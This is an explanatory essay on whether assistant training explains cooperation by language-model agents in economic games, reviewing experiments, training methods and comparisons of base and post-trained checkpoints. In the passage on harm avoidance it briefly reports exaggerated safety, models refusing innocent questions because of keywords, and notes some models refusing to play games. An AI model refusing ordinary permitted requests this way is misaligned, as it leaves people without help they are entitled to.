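# Assistant training as an explanation for cooperative behaviour in language-model agents

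## What the experiments measure, and why assistant training might explain it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when other software describes a situation to it, carries out the action named in its reply, and feeds the result back for the next reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, calls this software the harness. Researchers have had such agents play the games that economists use to study people, and the agents have often shared money and declined to gain at another player's expense.

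Companies had trained most of these models as assistants before researchers tested them in games. Assistant training rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies to a user, and a model that gives things away in a game may be responding to the other player as it would to a user. If so, the results reflect assistant training, and they are a poor guide to how an agent would behave if a company trained it to trade, negotiate or win. Alternatively, the models may have a stable disposition to cooperate, meaning a tendency that persists across wordings, tasks, incentives and further training. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the games measure and what the training rewards.

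### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking. Suppose each can either cooperate, by paying 1 to give the other player 3, or defect, by keeping the money. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
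| **You defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player pays, you end with 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player keeps the money, you end with 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so two players who reason like this get nothing, although they could have had 2 each. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

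Economists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 3), reward (R, 2), punishment (P, 0) and sucker's payoff (S, −1), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Many experiments add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every time. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since 4 is greater than 2. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), discussed below, used payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, which satisfy both conditions.

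Repeating the game can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the other player uses a strategy called Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 2 per round over an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting in the first round earns 3 and then nothing. A selfish player should therefore cooperate with this partner when 2/(1 − δ) exceeds 3, which happens when δ is above one third. So when the same two players meet repeatedly, the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates, can reflect self-interest as much as kindness. Playing a single round, or changing partners every round, removes most of the self-interested reasons to cooperate.

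Three other games recur in this literature. In the public goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. With four players and a doubled pot, a player gets back only half of each unit contributed, so contributions measure cooperation within a group. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to take what is left, which measures fairness or generosity when there is no strategic reason to show it. The ultimatum game lets the second player refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing. A refusal measures willingness to punish at one's own expense, while the offer reflects both fairness and fear of a refusal. PsyPost's *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human* describes a battery of tests that used the dictator game to measure altruism, the ultimatum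 game to measure fairness and spite, and the public goods game to measure cooperation and free-riding.

An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another, and "cooperative" in a paper's title may refer to any of them.

### From base model to assistant

The first and longest stage of training produces a base model. The developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. This stage does not reward niceness as such. Given a description of a prisoner's dilemma, a base model continues it the way a document of that kind would probably continue, whether the document is a psychology transcript, a textbook or a thriller.

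Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer supplies example replies and rewards the model for imitating them. In preference optimization a person or a trained judge compares two replies to the same prompt, and the training pushes the model towards the better one. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate scoring model to these judgments and then trains the language model to score well. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the scoring model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model for reference and minimizes

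−log σ( β [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)] ),

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a reply has risen since the frozen copy, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may stray from the copy. In both methods the reward depends on which reply a judge liked better. What the reply would bring about in the world enters only as far as the judge thinks of it.

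Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited one collection of such judgments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two replies, considering quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. In a sample of the replies preferred as "harmless", the auditors found that only 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to produce a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

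The behaviour this stage rewards is messier than the word "harmless" suggests, and it has little to do with game theory. Chehbouni and colleagues report that typical topics in the helpful part include cooking, history and holidays. The crowdworkers' provocations cluster around topics such as racist language, theft, pranks, violence and drugs. Bargaining with a rival over points does not appear among these topics. If training on such data makes a model cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, the model is generalizing from rather distant cases.

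Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a measurable result, such as a correct solution, code that passes its tests, a won game or money earned. The reward need not depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, come mostly from this stage of training. In one form, called payoff training, the reward is the agent's own score in an interaction with others. The incentives of the prisoner's dilemma then act on the model directly, because moves that earn more points become more probable.

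Developers can mix and repeat these stages, and all of them affect the released model. Assistant training, the part that rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies, happens mainly in SFT and preference optimization. An experimenter who has only the finished model cannot isolate the effect of assistant training.

### The early comparisons with people

The first experiments compared finished models with people. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. The model tended towards fairness and cooperation, as people do, and in the dictator game its tendency towards fairness was stronger than that of the human participants.

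*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested the assistant versions of GPT-3.5 and two Meta models, Llama2 and Llama3. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. All three were rarely the first to defect, but they responded differently to how often the opponent cooperated. Llama2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, but switched abruptly to steady cooperation once the opponent's rate passed about 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with opponents that mostly defected, and fell short of full cooperation with one that always cooperated. Llama3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated nearly always.

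Because these opponents never reacted to anything the model did, defection earned more points than cooperation in every round, though the model had no way to be sure of this. Fontana and colleagues call Llama3's play exploitative, which seems a bit harsh. By their own analysis, it resembles Grim Trigger. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a Grim Trigger player with full memory sees the first defection after ten rounds on average, so it cooperates in only about ten rounds out of a hundred. A real exploiter would have defected against the opponent that never retaliates, but that was the only opponent Llama3 cooperated with.

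The comparison with people is also looser than the title suggests, because "at least as cooperative as people" depends a good deal on which people the models are compared with. Fontana and colleagues took their human figures from older experiments, and human play varies enormously with the set-up. In their summary of those experiments, when the temptation to defect is large and the game is likely to end soon, 70% to 90% of human strategies look most like constant defection; in longer games with milder temptation, people lean towards tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

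*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reported less friendly behaviour. GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once, although it forgave when the prompt mentioned that the partner could make mistakes. In the later journal version, which added human players, Akata and colleagues concluded that language models score particularly well in self-interested games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

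Newer work still finds a gap between models and people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) matched their prompts to established human experiments and tested open-source models in two settings. In one, the agent had a fixed partner. In the other, the prompt told the agent that its partner would change from round to round. With changing partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. This setting is more interesting because a player who will not meet the partner again has little to gain from building trust.

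So there is something to explain, at least for some models, but comparing a finished model with a group of people cannot show which stage of training is responsible. The assistant versions of Llama2 and Llama3, which come from the same company, played quite differently. Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training also do not show a simple rise in cooperation.

### Phelps and Russell on the "helpful assistant"

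Phelps and Russell questioned early on what such experiments sample. In their view, a prompt sets up a character, which they call a simulacrum, and that character plays the game, so the model contains no single player with a fixed character. The "helpful assistant" that the public meets is one simulacrum among many, typically set up by hidden text at the start of the conversation.

Their experiment varied the character, using fifteen role prompts in five groups: cooperative ("a diplomatic negotiator"), altruistic ("a selfless philanthropist"), selfish ("a cunning strategist"), competitive ("a ruthless equities trader") and control. Three versions of GPT-3.5 played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against simulated partners that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, starting with either cooperation or defection. The same characters also played a one-shot dictator game.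 The table gives the average cooperation rate in the first game and the average donation level in the second, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Role group | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

A sentence at the top of the prompt could halve or double the cooperation rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the control group played much like the cooperative group. Its odds of cooperating with a partner that always defected were about a third of its odds of cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be these models' default behaviour in social dilemmas.

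This supports the idea that the default role matters, but not very directly. The control group pooled three prompts: "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", and a blank prompt, so the averages do not isolate the effect of the assistant line. The instructions also told the model to decide consistently with its role, so some of the difference between groups is just the model following that instruction. The analysis also left out games in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid choice. Judging by the number of games in the design and the number in the analysis, this removed about 15% of the control group's prisoner's dilemmas but only about 4% of the cooperative group's. If the refusals came disproportionately from one kind of situation, the averages are off by an unknown amount.

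According to Phelps and Russell, the three versions of GPT-3.5 differ mainly in how much RLHF they had received. The November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time when given an altruistic role, whatever its partner did, and its partner's behaviour also made no significant difference when it was given a selfish role. The older versions drifted towards reciprocity in both roles. Phelps and Russell interpret this as the newer version having a better understanding of what altruism means in practice. Three versions of a commercial product may differ in other ways too, but on this evidence more preference training made the model follow its assigned role more faithfully rather than making it kinder.

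### How assistant training could produce cooperation

One possible explanation is that models learn to cooperate through preference optimization, which trains them to give the replies readers would choose. Most readers would probably choose a reply in which the model shares over one in which it keeps more for itself, so a model could acquire a general habit of giving the likeable answer. If so, cooperation should weaken when the answer contains nothing for a reader to like, for instance when the model has to reply with only a letter.

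The model may also be treating its counterpart as a user to please. Assistant training uses two-party conversations in which the model always serves the other party, and experiments tend to have the same setup. Phelps and Russell sent the partner's moves to the model in the type of message that normally carries a user's words, and their prompt described the partner as another person, waiting in the next room. If training has taught the model to oblige whoever writes those messages, it will oblige its opponent too. Cooperation should then fall when the counterpart is clearly another program, and fall further when the user is someone the agent represents, such as a shop owner whose money the agent would be giving away.

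Harm avoidance is the remaining candidate. Defection lowers another player's payoff, so training against harmful replies may make a model less likely to defect. The effect could be a shallow reaction to wording. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how models trained this way refuse innocent questions because they contain certain keywords, a failure known as exaggerated safety. Labelling an option "attack" or "betray" might be enough to make a model avoid it, whatever the payoffs. But an aversion to harm should reduce punishment as well as defection, which fits poorly with GPT-4's permanent retaliation after one defection.

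A helpful assistant also follows instructions, which complicates all of these mechanisms. Fontana and colleagues told the models to get as many points as they could. Phelps and Russell told them that the goal was to earn as much money as possible and, in the dictator game, to earn money for themselves. An assistant that saw the experimenter as the person to help would keep the money, which may explain the control group's low donations in the dictator game. Whether assistant training predicts cooperation therefore depends on whom the model treats as the user and what that person asked for.

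### Other explanations

Human text could account for much of the models' cooperation. People cooperate in social dilemmas more than textbook theory predicts, and they write about it constantly, so a model that predicts their writing will learn the pattern before assistant training begins. Phelps and Russell take this possibility seriously and cite experiments in which models played much as humans do without being given a special role. In the experiments in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), models likewise reproduced population-level human behaviour without persona prompts. If human text is the explanation, base models should cooperate about as much as assistants do.

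Gao and Raffo found that several models cooperate far more than people do, which is some evidence against explaining their cooperation as imitation of people. But models learn from what people write, which can differ from how people behave. Phelps and Russell mention studies in which people report intentions much more generous than their actions. Training on text full of good intentions could make a model nicer than the people who wrote it.

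A model may also recognize the game. The prisoner's dilemma is probably among the most discussed puzzles in social science, and the training data contains the standard advice to defect in a single game and use something like tit for tat in repeated play. If a model reproduces that advice, its choices reflect what it has read rather than any particular disposition. To guard against this, Akata and colleagues gave the options neutral labels, and Phelps and Russell wrapped the game in a story about investment projects and shuffled the colours, numbers and order of the choices. These changes hide the game's name but keep the ranking of the four payoffs that defines it, which a model may well recognize too.

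The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. At a reviewer's suggestion, Phelps and Russell ran a small extra study comparing the word "investment" with "donation" and with no such word, and found modest but significant effects. They also describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-4 almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma between two friends, but almost never did when the same game had a business, environmental or workplace setting. Repeating a single wording thousands of times therefore gives a precise estimate only of behaviour under that wording.

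Finally, the model may not understand its incentives. Fontana and colleagues tested this by asking the models about the rules, the history of moves and the current score. Most answers were between 80% and 100% accurate, but only after the researchers added running totals to the prompt, because Llama2 could not reliably add up its own points. Even so, one result shows how easily confusion can be mistaken for kindness. Against an opponent that defected in every round, Llama2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the full history of the game, it then drifted back towards cooperation, and by about the fiftieth round it was cooperating all the time. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama3 did not drift back in this way. The researchers suspect that Llama2 did so because of both a bias towards positive options and trouble with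 long prompts.

The questions were also limited, because a model can state every payoff correctly and still fail to work out that defection yields a higher payoff whatever the other player chooses.

These accounts are compatible, and the most plausible explanation may combine several. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate many characters, including ruthless traders and philanthropists. Assistant training makes one of them the default, but a prompt can elicit another. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work suggesting that this kind of training mostly changes the style of a model's output, not its underlying knowledge. If so, the model can still play the ruthless trader after assistant training, as Phelps and Russell's experiments with role prompts suggest.

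### Whether "confound" is the right word

A confound is a factor that could produce the measured behaviour even without the trait the researcher wants to infer. Calling assistant training a confound therefore seems to imply that the training hides a true disposition.

One can object that a language model has no tendencies apart from its training, since it starts as random numbers. Pretraining on human text is no more natural than preference optimization, and a base model is not the assistant's real self. Phelps and Russell make a similar point when they remark that there is no intrinsic simulacrum. On this view, training is like a person's upbringing, which we don't treat as a confound when it has made them honest.

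The objection is right that a model has no hidden self beneath its assistant training, but that training can still be a confound, depending on what one infers from the experiment. If the claim is that a particular model, as released, tends to cooperate in a particular game, assistant training is simply the cause, or part of it, and the experiment still supports the claim. The training is a confound if the claim is that language-model agents in general tend to cooperate, or that next year's trading agents will. Nearly every model in the sample has had assistant training, and the future agents may have had much less of it, or a great deal of other training on top. The shared training could therefore produce the whole result even if the broader claim were false.

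The remaining, practical question is whether the behaviour persists when the training, incentives or setting change. It can have an answer even if all of an agent's dispositions come from training. A cooperative habit from preference optimization might be very robust, and then its origin would hardly matter to someone who has to predict what the agent will do.

### Four tests of a stable disposition

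The first test is whether cooperation is stable across wordings. The researcher keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the labels, the cover story, the order of the options and the role in the prompt. Some variation is compatible with a stable disposition, since people respond to framing too, but a swing from nearly full cooperation to nearly none when nothing of substance has changed would count against one. If the prompt tells the model to be ruthless, a change in its behaviour may only show that it follows instructions.

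Stability across tasks means that the same agent behaves comparably in a public goods game, a negotiation, or a long simulation with more than two choices. Testing for it is the best protection against results that come from recognising a textbook game, and it also reveals tendencies that appear on only one measure. The control group in Phelps and Russell's experiment, for example, would have seemed cooperative if judged on the prisoner's dilemma alone.

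The test of competitive incentives leaves the model unchanged and makes defection worth more, or makes the agent's success depend on beating others. The difficulty, as Phelps and Russell acknowledge, is that language models do not get paid. Points and dollars in a prompt are words, and a model that forgoes them loses nothing. Johnson and Obradovich, in a study that Phelps and Russell describe, tried to get round this by "paying" a GPT-3.5 model through donations to OpenAI, and the model behaved more trustingly when the game was purely hypothetical. It is hard to interpret such a payment. A better version of the test gives the agent a goal it has to reach, such as a profit for the person it works for, and makes cooperation an obstacle to that goal.

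Further training is the most demanding test, and the only one that changes the model's parameters. Payoff training is its hardest form, because the temptation payoff then shapes the model instead of only appearing in the prompt. Passing has to be a matter of degree, since enough training on defection will presumably make any model defect, and that result would show very little. It is more useful to test whether cooperation survives the amount and kind of training that developers would apply for ordinary commercial reasons, without trying to preserve or remove it.

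## The same model before and after post-training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at several points in its training. Comparing them is the most direct way to test what post-training does to cooperation. GPT-3.5 and Llama3 differ in many ways, any of which could explain a gap in cooperation between them. Two checkpoints of one model share their architecture, size and pretraining text, so if the later one cooperates more, the training in between is the most likely cause.

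This comparison still has limits. Developers train assistants on conversations with special formatting, which base models have rarely seen. Sending both checkpoints the same plain text puts the assistant at a disadvantage, while sending each its usual format changes both the model and the prompt format. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. A base model that ignores the rules and names an option at random will cooperate half the time in a two-option game, and if the post-trained model cooperates less, the reason may be that it has begun to follow the instructions. Many of these experiments also use self-play, in which a model plays copies of itself, so changing the checkpoint changes the partners as well as the player. A checkpoint that is slightly quicker to retaliate meets partners that are also quicker to retaliate, and the difference can grow over a long game.

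### Twenty-one checkpoints in seven games

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven model families. Each family has a base model, a version after SFT, and a version after further preference optimization or reinforcement learning, which the paper labels "aligned". Four of the aligned versions were trained with DPO and two with RLHF. The seventh, from the DeepSeekMath family, is a mathematics model trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

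Six of the seven games, including the public goods game, offer two options. In the common-pool game, players take a little or a lot from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more the group takes. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but every volunteer pays the full cost. In the assurance game, players choose between a safe option and a joint project that pays more only if enough of them join. In the trust game, an investor can give money to two trustees, who receive a multiple of it and can return some. The exception is the traveler's dilemma, where players choose from a range of claims. The lower claimant gets a bonus and the higher one a penalty, so each player has a reason to claim slightly less than the other, though as a pair they do best if both claim the maximum.

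The sixth two-option game, the donation game, is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with 2 points and can give up c points to give b points to each of the other two. R is 2b/c, the benefit to others per point given up. Everyone ends with 2 + c(R − 1) points if all three donate, and with 2 if nobody does.

The seven games had 84 payoff settings in total. In each setting, every checkpoint made 20 one-shot decisions and played five games of 200 rounds against copies of itself, with either the previous two or the previous forty rounds visible. The prompts for repeated play gave the chance of another round as 99% and included an instruction to maximize long-run points. The model wrote a short rationale before choosing.

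The table gives average cooperation rates, in percent, with forty rounds visible. The last three columns show how many percentage points cooperation fell, based on a straight-line fit, as payoffs went from most to least favourable to cooperation.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned | Drop, base | Drop, SFT | Drop, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
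| Common pool | 65 | 31 | 23 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation | 54 | 14 | 10 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer | 76 | 47 | 40 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Assurance | 87 | 76 | 78 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Traveler's (size of claim, 0–100) | 40 | 67 | 62 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.2 |

On average, base models cooperated most in every two-option game, including the trust game. The gap was widest in the donation game, where base models donated about 54% of the time and the later checkpoints between 9% and 16%, depending on the payoffs. The later checkpoints were more cooperative than the base models only in the traveler's dilemma.

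The later checkpoints played the donation game poorly even by a selfish player's standards. By the reasoning in the previous section, a selfish player with two Grim Trigger partners should cooperate whenever the chance of another round exceeds 1/R. At the lowest R in the experiment, 1.1, that threshold is 91%, and the prompt gave the chance as 99%. Mutual defection is also stable once everyone expects it, so the models' play wasn't a logical error. But Liu and colleagues found that both later stages earned fewer points on average than the base models in the donation and public goods games, despite the instruction to maximize points.

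### The memory curse

Part of the explanation may be how models react to a long record of past play. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested seven released models in four games lasting up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt. It reports that cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect it calls the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 92% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. The count of 18 is a bit generous, since it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35%. Some models were unaffected. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated almost every time in three of the four games at every history length from one round up.

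In the trust game with eighty visible rounds, the researchers replaced 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. This suggests that a long prompt is not in itself the problem. Cooperation seems to fall because defections stay visible. With a two-round window, a defection disappears after two rounds, but with an eighty-round window it can provoke retaliation for much longer, and each retaliation joins the record. When the researchers paired agents with short and long histories, the long-history agents cooperated less. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout with eighty visible rounds cooperated 28 points less than its partner with two.

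Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B playing the trust game with eighty visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that models list past defections when they reason, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

That study covered only released models, so it could not show where in training the curse comes from. *COOPSHIFT* compares, at each training stage, how models play when they can see two past rounds and when they can see forty. Across the six two-option games, the longer history cut cooperation by an average of about 1 point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points at the aligned stage. All fourteen later checkpoints cooperated less with it, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more.

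Most of the extra decline is already present after SFT. The step from SFT to the aligned stage adds less than 3 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Preference optimization, which most directly rewards replies people like, therefore has no clear separate effect here.

### One-shot choices and shared records

The results differ when the models choose only once. For these decisions, Liu, Du and colleagues mostly compare the aligned stage with SFT. In the public goods game, aligned models contributed about 9 points more than SFT models in one-shot choices, but this advantage disappeared in repeated play. In the volunteer's dilemma, aligned models were 3 points ahead of SFT models in one-shot choices and 7 points behind in repeated play, and all seven model families shifted in this direction. The average difference also reversed in the common-pool game, though results varied much more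 between families. An evaluation based on single decisions could therefore suggest that preference optimization makes models more cooperative, while 200 rounds of play would suggest the opposite.

The paper gives cooperation rates for one model family at every stage of training. NVIDIA built Nemotron-Cascade from the base model Qwen3-8B and released six successive checkpoints. The table shows the average cooperation rate, in percent, in the six two-option games.

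| Checkpoint | One-shot | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58 | 61 | 54 |
| SFT | 39 | 56 | 46 |
| RLHF | 51 | 59 | 39 |
| Instruction-following RL | 66 | 68 | 56 |
| Mathematics RL | 63 | 69 | 58 |
| Coding RL | 60 | 63 | 56 |
| Software-engineering RL | 60 | 65 | 54 |

SFT lowered one-shot cooperation by 19 points and RLHF restored more than half of that, but RLHF also produced the lowest cooperation rate with a long history. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for obeying explicit constraints on its reply, which has no evident connection to kindness. Three further rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code made fairly little difference. These results come from a single model family, so the order of the stages may matter as much as their content. Still, they fit poorly with any theory in which each stage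 of assistant training makes a model a little nicer and each stage of outcome-based training makes it a little less so.

Self-play can't show whether a later checkpoint responds differently to the same history or only faces less cooperative partners. To separate the two, the researchers showed all checkpoints the same scripted histories and asked for one decision. Half the prompts said the game was about to end. The other half gave a 99% chance of another round, said the current action would be visible in future rounds, and asked for the highest long-run score. A player who cooperates to protect a relationship should cooperate more in the second case.

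In the common-pool game, telling the models that play would probably continue raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 at the aligned stage. The corresponding changes were −1, +5 and +4 points in the donation game and roughly 0, +2 and −4 in the public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, claims fell by 8, 11 and 18 points, a move away from cooperation. Later training thus made the models more responsive to this instruction in the common-pool game and the traveler's dilemma, but the response favoured cooperation only in the common-pool game.

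A further test used real records from earlier public goods games and covered only the SFT and aligned stages. Each model decided once with the record visible and once with it hidden. When play was likely to continue, showing the record lowered contributions from 58% to 42% after SFT and from 63% to 41% at the aligned stage. In the last round, it lowered them from about 52% to 36% after SFT and from 47% to 35% at the aligned stage. Strategy can't explain the drop in the last round. The models may be retaliating for bad treatment or just continuing the pattern in the record. Showing the record had a larger effect at the aligned stage than after SFT when play was likely to continue, and a smaller one in the last round, but the 97.5% interval for the size of this switch includes zero, so the switch is uncertain.

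### What the base models were doing

The fall from 54% to about 10% in the donation game may not be a loss of goodwill, because the 54% may not have reflected goodwill. Random choice between two options gives 50%, and the base models' average rate in that game barely moved when the payoffs changed. The table breaks the results down by model family. Its left half gives donation rates with forty visible rounds, in percent. Its right half gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grows from two rounds to forty, averaged over the six two-option games.

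| Family | Donation: base | SFT | Aligned | History effect: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −16 | −18 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96 | 9 | 4 | +1 | −6 | −10 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89 | 14 | 6 | +1 | −6 | −13 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48 | 27 | 15 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| InternLM2 | 42 | 31 | 35 | −8 | −2 | −3 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +2 | −14 | −9 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron | 1 | 4 | 3 | −6 | −11 | −20 |

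No base model except perhaps Mistral's is close to the average. At most two of them can fairly be described as flipping a coin. InternLM2's base model cooperated between 35% and 46% of the time in all five symmetric games, whatever the payoffs, roughly as a slightly biased coin would. Even this model reacted to a longer history, so it was not ignoring the prompt altogether.

The three families at the top have a different problem. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time in the same five games, at every payoff value, but in the traveler's dilemma it claimed close to the minimum, which is the uncooperative choice. A habit such as always picking the first option seems to fit these results better than generosity does, though this is a guess. That habit would produce both results if the prompts listed the cooperative action first in the two-option games and the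 lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. Incentives can't explain how DeepSeekMath's base model responded as the private advantage of taking more from the common pool rose steadily. Its rate of restraint went from 98% to 83%, then 84%, and back to 98%.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3 look much more like players who follow the rules. Both base models nearly always joined the project in the assurance game, where joining is worthwhile if the others join, and almost never donated in the donation game. OLMo 3's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as volunteering became more expensive. Post-training did not always make these two models less cooperative. In the public goods game, Qwen3's base model contributed 16% of the time, compared with 53% after SFT and 41% after RLHF. The Mistral family's contribution rate rose by more in that game, from 48% to 54% and then to 89%.

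The averages therefore depend heavily on three base models whose cooperation may mean very little. Without those three families, the donation rate still falls, from 23% to 16% and 13%, but the public goods rate rises, from 28% to 38% and 47%. Dropping families after seeing their results is a bad way to estimate an effect, so these figures are no better as estimates than the originals, but they show that even the direction of the average effect can depend on which models are in the sample.

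DeepSeekMath is another reason not to attribute the drop in donations to assistant training in particular. Its developers fine-tuned it to solve mathematics problems, yet its donation rate fell as sharply as those of the general assistants. If the base model's 96% was a quirk of how it picked labels, any training that made its answers depend on the question might have had the same effect.

The result on visible history is more robust. With the same three families excluded, a longer history still cuts cooperation by about 3 points in base models, 7 after SFT and 9 at the aligned stage, although InternLM2 shows the opposite pattern. But a longer history can hardly reduce cooperation in a model that barely uses the record of past play. The data therefore fit both the claim that post-training amplifies the memory curse and the claim that it teaches small models to use what is in the prompt. The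 steeper response to payoffs after post-training fits the second claim at least as well as the first.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers can compare checkpoints by having them play games or by testing how well each one predicts human choices. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) takes the second approach with 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and an "aligned" version from the same developer. "Aligned" here means any model with post-training, typically SFT plus preference optimization. The data are 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of repeated game: bargaining over a sum of money, deciding whether to believe a seller, negotiating a price, and playing ten-round matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

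For each decision, the model received the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. The researchers then read off the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. In bargaining, for example, the prediction was

p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)].

The model did not have to write anything, which avoids much of the problem of base models rambling or ignoring instructions. The score was the correlation between the model's predictions and people's choices.

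Base models predicted people better in 213 comparisons, and aligned models did in 22. The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allowed 480 comparisons, but the researchers excluded those in which either model gave too little probability to valid answers or neither predicted people tolerably well. Base models still led with other choices of cut-off. They also led when both models received the same format, winning about five times as often as aligned models whether both received identical plain text or both received the aligned model's chat format.

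The aligned models did better when there was no history to consider. They won 57 to 14 on 2,416 one-shot matrix games, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. In the repeated bargaining games, they led 61 to 32 in the first round, before there was any history, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. This pattern counts against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, because general damage should hurt in one-shot games too.

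Shapira and colleagues explain it by a normative bias: aligned models predict behaviour that people endorse, while base models predict what people do. The mathematics of preference optimization gives a reason to expect something like this. In common forms of the training, the ideal end point is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the probability of reply x before the training, r(x) is its reward, and β limits the model's movement as it does in DPO. Suppose a model gives 60% to forgiving a partner and 40% to retaliating, and judges prefer forgiveness by a reward difference equal to β. The odds of forgiving rise by a factor of e, from 1.5 to about 4.1, so forgiveness ends up at 80%. Retaliation becomes half as likely although people retaliate as often as before. In a one-shot choice this costs little if people mostly do the approved thing anyway. After several rounds of offers and insults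 it costs more.

However, "normative" can mean either what annotators approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, or what game theory recommends. The researchers measured the second. In one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so a model can become more normative in this sense without becoming more cooperative.

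The main score does not show which standard the models use, because correlation ignores the overall level of the predictions. If a model overestimated cooperation by 20 points in every situation, its correlation with human choices would be unchanged. The 213 wins show that base models better predict when people will cooperate or accept, but not that aligned models overestimate kindness.

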